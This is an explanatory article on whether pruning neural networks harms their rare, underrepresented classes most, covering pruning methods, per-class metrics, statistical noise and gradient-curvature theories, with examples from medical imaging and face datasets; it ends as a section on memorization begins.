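# Does pruning a neural network harm its underrepresented classes most?

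## What does it mean to say that pruning harms rare classes?

Pruning makes a trained neural network smaller by setting many of its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to zero. Engineers prune networks to save memory, energy and time, and they usually judge the result by overall accuracy, the share of test examples that the network labels correctly. Overall accuracy often barely changes, even when most of the weights are removed. But it is an average over all the categories, or classes, that the network distinguishes, so it can stay almost the same while accuracy on one class drops sharply.

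Several researchers suspect that when pruning removes weights from a network, its rare classes, those with fewer training examples, lose more accuracy than its other classes. *Prune Responsibly* (Paganini, 2020) used more than 100,000 image classifiers to test whether class imbalance and class complexity affect how well pruned networks do on each class. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) studies the idea in medical images and calls the effect "long-tail forgetting".

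Pruning harms a rare class if the network performs worse on that class after pruning than before. The dense network (the network before pruning) often performs badly on rare classes already, so poor performance after pruning does not by itself show harm. The hypothesis describes a tendency across many classes, so one unharmed rare class does not refute it. Rarity can also be correlated with harm without causing it, since rare classes may also be harder to classify. Paganini's pairing of imbalance with complexity reflects that concern.

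### How pruning works

An image classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. In a simple layer, each unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The last layer produces one score per class, and in the simplest case the class with the highest score becomes the label.

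Training sets the network's weights. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, and the training program calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce that loss. It moves every weight a small step in that direction, then repeats this with other examples many thousands of times. Outside the last layer, weights do not belong to particular classes. The same weight can contribute to the scores for "dog", "tractor" and "panda", so removing it can affect all three, by different amounts.

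Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, so they contribute nothing to its output. Magnitude pruning, the most common method in this literature, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, on the assumption that they matter least. It picks a threshold that yields the desired sparsity, which is the fraction of weights removed, and keeps every weight whose absolute value reaches that threshold. Suppose a tiny network has ten weights: 0.91, −0.64, 0.48, −0.35, 0.22, 0.15, −0.09, 0.05, −0.02 and 0.01. At 50% sparsity the first five remain, including the two negative ones, because the method ignores sign. At 90% sparsity only 0.91 remains. The ranking doesn't use class labels, so any harm to rare classes is a side effect.

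The full procedure is to train, rank, remove and then retrain, which means training the surviving weights further to make up for the lost ones. Many recipes repeat this cycle several times. Paganini's removes 20% of the remaining weights in each round, so sparsity after r rounds is 1 − 0.8ʳ, or about 49% after three rounds, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty. Other recipes remove weights gradually during the original training. *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?* (Holste, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) removes weights from a finished network in a single step and does not retrain. These procedures are all called pruning, so two networks at 90% sparsity may have had very different opportunities to make up for the lost weights.

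Engineers train large networks and then prune them because networks that start out small had not matched the accuracy of large ones pruned after training, as Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) explain in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 300 papers, puts the reduction in model size at 10 to 100 times without significant loss of accuracy. One of its examples, the image recognition network Inception-V3, has 27 million weights and needs 5.7 billion arithmetic operations to run. At 90% sparsity, 2.7 million weights would remain. The saving in time is less certain than the saving in storage, because a chip runs the pruned network faster only if its hardware and software can skip the zeros.

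Such savings matter most where memory and power are limited, such as on phones, in battery-powered sensors, and in clinics whose equipment cannot run a large model. Hooker and colleagues thought that many of the algorithms on an ordinary phone had probably already been pruned or compressed in some other way.

### Head classes, tail classes and the imbalance ratio

A class's frequency is the number of training examples it has. A long-tailed dataset has a few head classes with many examples each and many tail classes with few. *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues, 2024) traces the popularity of the term "long tail" to Chris Anderson's book *The Long Tail*, about the many niche products whose combined sales can rival those of the bestsellers.

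The imbalance ratio, the usual measure of how uneven a dataset is, divides the size of the largest class by the size of the smallest. Yuan (2026), in *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, gives a range from 10 to more than 1,000 for real datasets. Researchers also make long-tailed datasets by removing examples from balanced ones. Yuan's most uneven version of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, has 500 training images in the largest class and 5 in the smallest, a ratio of 100. Each class is about 4.5% smaller than the one before it, so half of the classes have fewer than 50 images.

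Medical datasets are naturally long-tailed. In the chest X-ray dataset that Khalid and colleagues use, 44,625 training images are labeled "No Finding" and 88 show pneumomediastinum (air trapped in the middle of the chest), an imbalance ratio of 507. In their skin dataset, the largest class has 10,944 images of ordinary moles and the smallest has 203 of dermatofibromas, a ratio of about 54.

How few images make a class rare depends on the dataset. Khalid and colleagues count a class as head above 1,000 training images and as tail below 500, which puts dermatofibroma well within the tail. In Yuan's thinned-out CIFAR-100, a class of 203 images would rank about twentieth out of a hundred, and no class would count as head by Khalid's thresholds. The hypothesis can still apply to both datasets because it is about how classes rank against each other within one network, and it doesn't depend on a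 fixed number of images below which a class is in danger.

### What overall accuracy hides

Measuring what pruning does to a single class requires that class's recall, the share of its test examples that the network labels correctly. Paganini calls this class accuracy. Overall accuracy is the average of the recalls, with each class weighted by its share of the test set.

Take a test set of 900 common cases and 100 rare ones, and suppose that pruning leaves the common class untouched:

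| | Common class (900 cases) | Rare class (100 cases) | All 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 855 correct, recall 95% | 70 correct, recall 70% | 925 correct, accuracy 92.5% |
| Pruned network | 855 correct, recall 95% | 50 correct, recall 50% | 905 correct, accuracy 90.5% |

Overall accuracy falls by two points, which many engineers would accept for a much smaller network, but recall on the rare class falls by twenty points, leaving half of the rare cases mislabeled.

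Accuracy would also have fallen by two points if both classes had lost two points of recall. The network would then label 837 common and 68 rare cases correctly, 905 in all, and accuracy would again be 90.5%. Accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish a pruned network that loses recall equally in both classes from one that loses it only in the rare class, which makes up a tenth of the cases.

The rarer a class is in the test set, the less its losses show in overall accuracy. A twenty-point loss in recall lowers accuracy by two points if the class makes up a tenth of the test set, but by only 0.2 points if it makes up 1%, which is easy to mistake for noise between training runs. This arithmetic holds whether or not the hypothesis is true, so it shows that heavy losses on rare classes could go unnoticed, but not that they occur. It also depends on how rare a class is in the test set, whereas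 the hypothesis concerns how rare it was in training. Whether a drop in recall is the fairest way to compare the damage to an easy class with the damage to a hard one is a separate problem.

### Three things that go by the name of "the long tail"

Much of the writing on pruning says that it harms "the long tail", and the phrase covers at least three different things.

One is the rare class defined above, such as pneumomediastinum among chest findings or pandas in a collection of mostly dog pictures. Anyone with the training labels can count its examples.

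Another is a rare subgroup inside a class. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification*, separate imbalance between classes from imbalance between the attributes within a class, such as colour, posture or background. They point out that the attributes can be long-tailed even when every class has the same number of images. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, train networks to sort celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset into blond and not blond. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images, and blond people whom the dataset labels as not male make up 14%. Blond men are not a class of their own. They share the label "blond" with about sixteen times as many other people, so a network can reach high recall on the blond class while mislabelling most of the men in it.

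The third is the atypical image, such as a bird at an odd angle, half hidden by leaves, in a class with thousands of clear pictures of birds. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, uses "long tail" for both rare and atypical instances, and models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, many of them tiny, which need not match any category a person would name. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, look for such images by measuring how much more likely a network is to label a training image correctly if that image was in its training set. A large difference means that the other images did little to help the network label that one. But some images with large differences are mislabelled rather than unusual, and it does no harm when a network stops reproducing a wrong label.

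Whether a group is a class or a subgroup can depend on the labels. Feldman observes that bird species are subpopulations when the label is "bird" and classes when the labels are species. Evidence about rare subgroups may therefore be suggestive about rare classes, but it doesn't test the hypothesis, because a rare subgroup shares its label with a majority that also influences what the model learns about the class, a difficulty that rare classes don't face.

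Much of the evidence cited for the hypothesis concerns subgroups or atypical images. The most cited work is the 2019 paper by Hooker and colleagues, which compares groups of pruned and dense networks on ImageNet (a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes), CIFAR-10 and CelebA. It identifies the images for which the pruned networks' most frequent label differs from that of the dense networks, a definition that doesn't depend on the number of training examples. The paper's phrase "long-tail of less frequent instances" refers to individual images, not classes, but the review by Zhang and colleagues cites it for the observation that pruning lowers accuracy on "infrequent classes". ImageNet and CIFAR-10 have hardly any infrequent classes. *Attend Who is Weak* (2022), a paper on pruning and medical images, describes ImageNet and the CIFAR datasets as "artificially class-balanced" and notes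 that they contain other hidden imbalances, such as differences in difficulty between classes. If pruning damages some classes of a balanced dataset more than others, class frequency cannot be the reason.

### Who bears the loss

*Long-Tailed Classification Based on Coarse-Grained Leading Forest and Multi-Center Loss* (2023) lists rare diseases, critical events and characteristics of minority groups as examples of what tail classes may represent. But rare classes are not always serious ones. Dermatofibroma, the rarest class in the skin dataset above, is a harmless growth, so a network that misses more of them does little direct harm. Pneumomediastinum, by contrast, can be a sign of a torn airway or esophagus.

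When the rare class is a serious disease, the patients who have it bear the loss. In the example of 900 and 100 cases, twenty people whom the dense network would have diagnosed correctly now get a wrong answer. They can't protect themselves, because they would need to know their diagnosis to know that the network is unreliable for them. The benefits go instead to the maker of the device, to the clinic that can now afford it, and to patients with common conditions, who get the same answer faster. A clinic that would otherwise have had no network may still be better off with the pruned one, but it can only judge that if somebody has measured recall on the rare disease.

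A group of people can be a class, as in a system that sorts recordings by language or dialect. More often, the group is spread across several classes, like the blond men in CelebA. The hypothesis about rare classes then does not strictly cover it, although the unfairness may be just as great. In their 2020 paper, Hooker and colleagues list hiring, health care, self-driving cars and face recognition as sensitive fields that use compressed networks. The people who decide how much accuracy to give up in these fields are rarely the ones affected by the loss. Paganini notes that developers usually set a limit on the acceptable loss of performance. The pruned network in the example would meet a limit of two points of overall accuracy.

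## How is the damage to each class measured?

Researchers compare a class's recall before and after pruning in several ways, and the choice of method can determine whether the rare class or the common one appears to suffer more. In an invented example, a network has two classes with equally many test cases. Pruning lowers recall on the common class from 90% to 80% and on the rare class from 40% to 32%, so overall accuracy falls from 65% to 56%. In the formulas below, R₀ and R are a class's recall before and after pruning, and A₀ and A are the network's overall accuracy before and after.

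### Absolute and relative drops

The absolute drop is R₀ − R. The common class loses 10 points and the rare class 8, so by this measure pruning harms the common class more. If the classes are diseases, the pruned network misdiagnoses ten more of every hundred patients with the common disease and eight more of every hundred with the rare one.

The relative drop, (R₀ − R) / R₀, divides that loss by the recall the class started with. It is 11% for the common class and 20% for the rare one, which reverses their ranking by absolute loss.

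The absolute drop in recall can't exceed the recall a class started with, so a class at 40% can lose at most 40 points. The relative drop exaggerates small changes in classes that the dense network hardly recognized. A fall from 5% to 3%, for example, is a 40% loss. Rare classes usually start with lower recall, so the hypothesis that pruning harms them most is harder to confirm with absolute drops than with relative ones.

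Another approach is to count damaged classes. Biswas (2026), in *Input-Layer Starvation*, pruned networks that sort internet traffic into 34 types, most of them attacks. Biswas calls a class materially damaged if, in at least three of five runs, its recall falls by at least 10 points and by more than twice the standard deviation of its dense recall between training runs. If the drops in the example were typical and the runs varied little, the common class would count as damaged and the rare class would not. With a threshold of 5 points, both would count. In Biswas's worst-affected type of network, 22 classes are damaged with a threshold of 5 points, 17 with 10 points and 14 with 15 points. A class with dense recall below 10% cannot meet the 10-point rule, even if the pruned network gets every case wrong.

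### Comparing a class with the whole network

Pruning often lowers overall accuracy, so several researchers ask whether a class loses more accuracy than the network as a whole. In *Balancing Act*, Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023) subtract the drop in overall accuracy from the drop for each group and call the result the excess accuracy gap: (R₀ − R) − (A₀ − A). A positive value means the group fared worse than the network as a whole. In the example, overall accuracy drops by 9 points, so the gap is +1 point for the common class and −1 for the rare one. In *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022) use excessive loss, which is the rise in the average value of the loss function for a group after pruning.

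In their 2019 paper, Hooker and colleagues start from the null hypothesis that the ratio of a class's recall to overall accuracy stays the same after pruning, but they test the difference between recall and accuracy instead. They train 30 dense networks and 30 pruned networks at each sparsity, and subtract overall accuracy from recall for every class in every network. They then compare the dense and pruned averages using Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between the averages by its standard error and doesn't assume that the two sets of networks vary equally. If a difference at least that large would arise at most 5% of the time without any real effect (p ≤ 0.05), they count the class as disproportionately affected, whether it gained or lost.

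In the example, the rare class loses ground by the ratio but gains ground by the difference. Its ratio falls from 40/65 = 0.62 to 32/56 = 0.57 because its accuracy falls by 20% in relative terms and the network's by only 14%. Its difference goes from −25 to −24 points because its accuracy falls by 8 points and the network's by 9. If the difference varied between trainings with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, Welch's test on 30 dense and 30 pruned networks would give a t-value of about 2.6, so the rare class would count as having gained significantly by this measure.

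*Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm* (Good, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes this analysis as ratio-based, which fits the stated hypothesis but not the quantity in the t-test. The paper's own measure starts from the same difference, R − A, which it calls the recall balance, and divides it by overall accuracy to get the normalized recall balance, (R − A) / A. The intensification ratio is the normalized balance after pruning divided by the normalized balance before. A ratio above 1 means that a below-average class has moved further below average, or an above-average class further above it, in proportion to overall accuracy.

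| Measure | Common class (90% to 80%) | Rare class (40% to 32%) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 10 points | 8 points |
| Relative drop | 11% | 20% |
| Recall minus overall accuracy | from +25 to +24 points | from −25 to −24 points |
| Excess accuracy gap | +1 point | −1 point |
| Normalized recall balance | from +0.385 to +0.429 | from −0.385 to −0.429 |
| Intensification ratio | 1.11 | 1.11 |

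The gap to overall accuracy narrows by a point, but the normalized gap widens because it is divided by accuracy, which has shrunk by a larger proportion. If every class loses the same number of points, the intensification ratio always rises above 1. Good and colleagues anticipate the objection that falling accuracy alone produces their effect, and answer that removing weights at random also lowers accuracy but doesn't push their summary measure above 1.

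That summary measure is α, the slope of a straight line through the origin fitted to a plot of each class's normalized balance after pruning (b) against its normalized balance before (b₀). The formula is α = Σ b₀b / Σ b₀², which is an average of the intensification ratios that gives more weight to classes whose accuracy is far from the overall accuracy. Both ratios in the example are 1.11, so α is also 1.11.

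The weighting matters because the ratio is unstable for classes near the average. In one of the paper's networks, a class had a dense recall of 90.3% when accuracy was 90.26%. Its intensification ratio was −64, and one more error among its 1,000 test images would have changed the sign. That class alone lowered the network's unweighted average to −5.0, while α stayed between 1.3 and 1.7 in all 30 networks of that type. However, α relates the effect of pruning to a class's dense recall, not its frequency, so α alone can't show that pruning harms rare classes more.

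### Average precision

Recall depends on the rule that turns scores into labels. A chest X-ray can show several diseases at once, so the network scores each disease separately, and someone has to choose the score above which that disease counts as present. Holste and colleagues avoid that choice by using average precision (AP), which depends only on how the network ranks the test images.

AP for hernia is calculated from a list of all the images, sorted from highest hernia score to lowest. At each position, precision is the share of images so far that show a hernia, and recall is the share of all hernias found so far. Each rise in recall is multiplied by the precision at that position, and AP is the sum of these products. If there are two hernias, ranked first and fourth, AP is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. If pruning moves the first hernia down to second place, AP falls to ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = 0.5, a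 relative change of −33%.

Holste and colleagues calculate this relative change for each class at every sparsity from 0 to 95%, in five-point steps, and take the median of 30 training runs. Relative change lets them compare easy classes with hard ones. They also record the first sparsity at which a class's median AP has fallen by 20%. Khalid and colleagues use both measures in their 2026 study, with three runs. The invented example lacks the scores needed to calculate AP, but if the 20% rule were applied to recall, the rare class would just have reached the threshold and the common class would be little more than halfway there. The rule shows how early a class is harmed but not how far it falls afterwards, and it gives no value for a class that never loses 20%.

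Relative change in AP can exaggerate the harm to rare classes. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) notes that a classifier that guesses at random has an AP equal to the share of test cases that belong to the class. In the chest X-ray test set that Khalid and colleagues use, "No Finding" applies to 8,015 of 21,081 images and calcification of the aorta to 55, so guessing gives an AP of about 0.38 for the first and 0.003 for the second. Suppose the dense network's APs were 0.60 and 0.10. If pruning reduced the network to guessing, the common class would lose 37% of its AP and the rare class 97%, even though the network had lost all ability to recognize either. At extreme sparsity, some correlation between rarity and relative loss could therefore come from the measure alone. Subtracting each class's guessing level from its dense and pruned APs before computing the relative change would remove this bias.

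The area under the ROC curve (AUC) avoids the problem. It is the probability that a random image with the disease scores higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5 for every class. Holste and colleagues rejected AUC because it can look too good when a class is rare. *Metrics reloaded* illustrates this with a simulation of a rare class in which AUC is 0.95 and AP is only 0.32. But *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves that, if the imbalance is severe enough, the area under the precision-recall curve, which AP estimates, favors subpopulations in which the label is more common. It advises against that measure where fairness between subpopulations matters.

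### When the ranking survives but the labels change

AP and AUC can stay the same while recall falls sharply. Suppose a network gives every rare case a score of 0.6 and every other case 0.3, and labels anything above 0.5 as rare. If pruning lowers these scores to 0.45 and 0.2, the rare cases still rank above all the others, so AP and AUC don't change, but recall on the rare class falls from 100% to zero.

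Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, found a milder version of this in networks that label 40 attributes of celebrity photographs, such as whether a person has a mustache. Between the dense networks and those at 99.5% sparsity, average AUC fell only from 80.5% to 79.7%, and accuracy rose slightly. But as sparsity increased, the networks predicted the less common label less often. The dense networks predicted it 90% as often as it occurred, on average, and the sparsest networks 81%. Recall on the less common label can't exceed this ratio, so it averaged at most 81% in the sparsest networks. The researchers then chose a new threshold for each attribute so that the networks predicted each label as often as it occurred. This reduced the networks' tendency to exaggerate links between attributes and categories such as sex or age.

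In a more extreme case from Biswas, recall on one type of attack fell from 87% to 21% after pruning. Biswas then trained a simple new classifier for each collapsed class on the output of the pruned network's second-to-last stage. These classifiers reached an AUC above 0.908 for every class, on average only 0.007 below what the same method achieved with the dense network. The pruned network still held the information needed to recognize the attacks but no longer turned it into the right labels. Recall therefore measures the damage to a user who sees only the labels, while the AUC shows that an engineer who can still adjust the network may be able to repair much of it.

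### Noise in small classes

A rare class often has few test cases as well as few training examples, which makes its recall uncertain. The standard error of a recall p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). A recall of 40% would have a standard error of 6.6 points for the 55 X-rays with a calcified aorta, but only about half a point for the 8,015 images without a finding. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual error bars, which assume a bell-shaped distribution, fail with fewer than a few hundred cases. They can extend below zero or above 100%, or have zero width when every answer is right.

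Testing both networks on the same images gives a more precise comparison than these figures suggest, because only the images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in recall. Suppose the dense network gets 22 of the 55 right, and the pruned network gets six of those wrong but two others right. Recall falls from 40% to 33%, and the standard error of that 7-point drop is about 5 points, compared with 9 if each network were tested on a different set of 55 images. Even so, the drop could easily be due to chance. The relative drop is 18%, and one more error would take it past 20%.

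Training more networks with different random seeds (which set the starting weights and the order of the examples) is necessary, but it doesn't make up for a small test set. In Biswas's five dense networks, macro-F1, a score that combines precision and recall and averages over the classes, had a standard deviation of 0.006. After pruning by the most damaging recipe, the standard deviation was 0.164 and scores ranged from 0.009 to 0.405, so a single pruned network could have been very misleading. But testing thirty networks on the same 55 X-rays gives a precise estimate only for those X-rays, and results on other X-rays of the disease could differ. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found that for fully trained networks, the variance in accuracy between runs was about 20 times larger on a fixed test set than it would be on an unlimited supply of new images. That result concerns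 the overall accuracy of unpruned networks, and pruned networks may have larger differences that would persist on new images.

A balanced test set measures every class's recall about equally precisely, but measuring the rare classes more precisely requires collecting more rare cases. Discarding common cases until every class has 55 only makes the common classes' recalls less precise. ImageNet's test set is balanced but has only 50 images per class. Balance also affects any measure that involves overall accuracy. If the common class made up 90% of the test cases in the invented example, pruning would lower accuracy from 85% to 75.2%. The rare class's gap to overall accuracy would then narrow by 1.8 points instead of 1, even though the different mix of test cases doesn't change either class's recall.

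Testing many classes separately produces false alarms. Hooker and colleagues run one test for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and describe no correction. With a cutoff of 0.05, about 50 classes would appear significant by chance even if compression affected none disproportionately. They count 68 at 30% sparsity, and 58 when they prune nothing and store the weights in 16 bits instead of 32. Neither count is far above 50, but the count at 90% sparsity is 637. A Bonferroni correction, which Good and colleagues use, divides the cutoff by the number of tests, so for 1,000 classes p would have to be below 0.00005. A study of rare classes can also avoid most of these tests by calculating a single correlation between class frequency and damage, as Holste and colleagues do.

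### Which measure answers which question

For a hospital deciding whether to use a pruned network, the absolute drop in recall is the most useful number, because it gives the extra errors per hundred patients with a disease. The relative drop gives the fraction of the network's original recall on a class that pruning removed. Researchers can compare a class's loss with that of the whole network in points, using the excess accuracy gap, or in proportions, using the ratio of recall to accuracy. The slope α shows whether pruning widens the proportional gap between strong and weak classes, whatever their frequency. Changes in AP or AUC show whether the network can still rank the cases, and the first sparsity with a 20% loss shows how far the network can be pruned before a class loses that much.

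To test whether pruning harms rare classes most, a study must relate one of these measures to the number of training examples in each class. If the absolute and relative drops both grow as classes get rarer, the result doesn't depend on which of the two the researchers chose. If only the relative drop grows, as in the invented example, the reason may be that rare classes had lower recall before pruning.

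## Why would having few training examples make a class fragile?

Magnitude pruning ranks weights without using class labels, so if it harms rare classes most, those classes must depend on the weights differently from common ones. The most detailed proposed explanation, a theory Tran and colleagues published in 2022, is based on how steeply a class's loss rises when the weights change. Another proposed explanation is that a network has to memorize its rare examples one by one, which takes capacity that pruning removes. A theory from 2026 suggests that rare features end up with smaller weights, which magnitude pruning removes first.

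### A limit on how much a class can lose

Let w stand for the weights of the dense network, w′ for the weights after pruning, with zeros in place of the removed ones, and d = w′ − w for the change. L(w) is the average loss over the training examples of one class. The excessive loss of that class is L(w′) − L(w). Tran and colleagues estimate it with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives at that point:

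L(w′) − L(w) = d·g + ½ d·Hd + terms of order ‖d‖³

Here g is the class's gradient, a list of the slopes of its average loss with respect to each weight. H is its Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describe how those slopes change as the weights move. ‖d‖ is the length of d, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The first term is largest if d points in the same direction as g, in which case it equals the product of their lengths. The second is largest if d points in the direction in which the loss curves upward most sharply. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, λ, measures the curvature in that direction. Together these give an upper bound:

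excessive loss ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖d‖ + ½ λ × ‖d‖² + terms of order ‖d‖³

All the classes share one network, so ‖d‖ is the same for each. Only the gradient norm ‖g‖ and the curvature λ differ, and the same pruning can harm a class more when either is large.

The ten-weight network from the first section shows how the bound grows with sparsity. Removing its five smallest weights gives ‖d‖ = 0.18, and removing nine gives 0.92. The gradient term therefore becomes about five times as large and the curvature term about 25 times as large, so differences between classes that hardly matter at 50% sparsity can matter a great deal at 90%. But a Taylor expansion is reliable only for small changes, and at 90% sparsity the higher-order terms may be as important as these two. Retraining also changes the surviving weights, which can increase ‖d‖, and therefore the bound, even as the loss falls.

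### Why a small class can have a steep slope

Training settles at a point where the gradient of the overall loss is zero. The overall loss is an average over all examples, so its gradient is the average of the class gradients, each weighted by the size of its class. With 900 examples of a common class and 100 of a rare one,

900 × g(common) + 100 × g(rare) = 0, so g(rare) = −9 × g(common).

Suppose a common class has nine times as many training examples as a rare one. Once training has converged, the rare class's average gradient is nine times as long as the common class's. Some small change to the weights would considerably lower the average loss on the rare class, but it would raise the average loss on the common class by a ninth as much. Because there are nine times as many common examples, the two effects cancel and the change wouldn't reduce the total loss. Tran and colleagues use this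 argument to prove that the larger of two groups can't have the larger gradient norm, and they use the result to explain why pruning hurts underrepresented groups more.

It also matters that the two classes' slopes have opposite signs. Suppose pruning removes a single weight of 0.5, and the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is −0.01 for the common class and +0.09 for the rare one. The weight changes by −0.5, so to a first approximation the common class's loss rises by 0.005 and the rare class's loss falls by 0.045, which means pruning helps the rare class. If the weight were −0.5 instead, the rare class's loss would rise by 0.045 and the common class's would fall by 0.005. The gradient term of the bound is 0.045 for the rare class in both cases, because the bound ignores direction. The bound therefore shows that pruning could change the rare class's loss more, but not whether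 that loss will rise or fall.

*FairCompressAgent* (2026) describes a system for compressing networks to run on programmable chips. It uses the same expansion for each demographic group and keeps the signs, but it chooses which weights to change using only the curvature term. Each weight's score is half its squared change multiplied by the difference between two groups' curvatures, with the better-performing group's curvature scaled by an adjustable factor. Since the score is only an estimate, the system then retrains the compressed network and measures its performance on each group.

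### Where the cancellation argument fails

The proof by Tran and colleagues covers only two groups. With more than two classes, the smallest class need not have the largest gradient. Suppose three classes have 600, 300 and 100 examples, and their mean slopes with respect to some weight are 0.01, −0.02 and 0. The sum over all examples is 600 × 0.01 − 300 × 0.02 + 100 × 0 = 0, so training can settle there even though the smallest class has zero slope. In a network with a hundred classes, the gradients of the 99 larger classes can cancel in the same way. A rare class can still have a large mean gradient when the sum is zero, because its few examples contribute little to the total.

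The argument is also weaker if the network fits its training data almost perfectly. An example's gradient is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the correct answer. If the network gives every training example a probability close to 1 for its own class, all the class gradients are close to zero, and even a ninefold difference between them is small. Feldman and Zhang put the training accuracy of standard methods at 95 to 100%, so this case is common. The curvature term also shrinks in such a network, so any damage from pruning would have to come from higher-order terms, which the theory doesn't analyze.

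With weight decay, a penalty that pulls every weight toward zero during training, the class gradients no longer have to sum to zero. Training instead settles where the average gradient offsets that pull. Tran and colleagues trained their networks with a weight decay of 0.0001, which requires an average slope of −0.0001 for a weight of 1. The common and rare classes could both have that slope, in which case the ninefold difference would disappear. Weight decay matters most when the class gradients are already small, as they are in a network that fits its training data well.

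A class can also have a large mean gradient but little effect on the overall loss. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) found that rarer classes have smaller gradients and less curvature in the overall loss, mainly because each class counts in proportion to its frequency. A pruning method that keeps the weights with the greatest effect on the overall loss could therefore discard weights that matter only to a rare class, even if that class depends heavily on them.

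### Distance from the decision boundary

Tran and colleagues connect the curvature term to the decision boundary, where a network is equally inclined toward two labels. For a network with two classes, they show that λ can't exceed the average, over the class's examples, of a sum of two parts. The first part is p(1 − p) times the square of how strongly the output responds to changes in the weights, where p is the predicted probability of one of the classes. The second is the prediction error times the curvature of the output. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 on the boundary, where p = 0.5, but falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. If pruning lowers the probability of the correct class by 0.1, an example that started at 0.55 gets the wrong label, while one that started at 0.95 keeps the correct label.

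Rare classes may lie closer to the boundary because of another cancellation. *CRCEN* (2019), a paper on training with imbalanced data, describes it for two classes. The last layer adds a constant to each class's score, and training adjusts these constants until the total error on one class equals the total error on the other. If the common class has ten times as many images, the rare class's average error must therefore be ten times as large. In the example with 900 and 100 images, suppose the common images get an average probability of 0.98 for their own class. Their average error is 0.02, so the rare images' average error is 0.18 and their average probability is 0.82. If every image were at its class's average, p(1 − p) would be 0.02 for the common class and 0.15 for the rare one.

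This argument is stronger than the one about gradients, because each error is a single number between 0 and 1 and has no direction. With more classes, however, it also allows exceptions. The total probability that the network fails to assign to a class on the class's own examples must equal the total probability it wrongly assigns to that class on examples of other classes. If a rare class looks like nothing else in the dataset, the network wrongly assigns it hardly any probability, so the class's own examples can be far from the boundary.

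*Striking the Right Balance with Uncertainty* (2019) proves that when classes are highly imbalanced, the learned boundary is very likely to leave the rare class a smaller region than the best possible boundary would. *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (2019) derives an error bound for each class, which implies that classes with few examples need larger margins (more distance between their training examples and the boundary). Ordinary training therefore tends to leave rare classes less room than they need.

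A rare class can be fragile even when the model fits all its training images. According to *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025), which studies models large enough to fit all their training data, noise from the majority's examples comes to dominate the last-layer weights of the rare classes. New images of a rare class may then be near the decision boundary even if its training images are not.

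But sharp curvature doesn't always mean harm. *Escaping Saddle Points for Effective Generalization on Class-Imbalanced Data* (2022) measured the Hessian separately for each class, in networks trained with extra weight on tail classes in the later stages. Head classes ended up where the loss curves upward, and tail classes at saddle points, where it curves upward in some directions and downward in others. Moving the weights in a downward-curving direction can reduce the loss on a tail class, but λ doesn't show this because it measures only the sharpest upward curvature.

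### The UTKFace measurements

Tran and colleagues tested their theory mainly on UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. They trained ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million weights, to predict ethnicity, so each ethnic group was also a class. White faces made up 42% of the images, Black faces 19%, Asian and Indian faces 15% each, and a group called "Others" 7%. They then pruned the network to several levels of sparsity by removing its smallest weights, and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

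Accuracy on White faces hardly changed as sparsity increased, and rose at the highest sparsity levels. Accuracy on "Others" started much lower and fell sharply. Smaller groups generally had larger gradient norms in the dense network, and groups with sharper curvature were closer to the decision boundary and had lower accuracy. VGG-19, a larger network, showed similar results.

These 2022 results fit the theory, but five groups are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences. "Others" combines people who fit none of the four named groups, so it may be harder to recognize for reasons unrelated to its size. The theory itself makes it likely that size and difficulty will be confused. Tran and colleagues show that a group's gradient norm can't exceed the group's average of prediction error times the sensitivity of the network's output, so a group that the network predicts badly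 can have a large gradient at any size. Their proposed remedy therefore equalizes the groups' losses rather than their sizes.

They came closer to isolating size by repeating one group's training images 5, 10 or 20 times in a ResNet-50 network. Men and women are about equally common in UTKFace, and before any images were repeated, men had the larger gradient norm. With enough repetition, the men's norm fell below the women's. The same happened for each of three age groups out of nine. This is good evidence that a group's weight in the training loss affects its gradient norm. But the test measured gradients, not the damage from pruning, and repeating images adds weight to a group without adding variety. The initial gap between men and women also suggests that training had not reached the point the proof assumes, where gradients cancel exactly and two equally large groups have equal gradient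 norms.

More recently, Biswas attributed most of the damage in small neural networks for internet traffic to the pruning recipe, and a smaller part to the kind of intrinsic harm that Tran and colleagues describe.

### Rare cases and memorization

The theory of gradients and curvature averages over a class's examples, whereas Feldman starts from single examples. An example's memorization score is how much more often networks label it correctly when it is in the training set than when it isn't. An image labeled correctly 95% of the time when it is in the training set and 20% of the time when it isn't has a score of 0.75.

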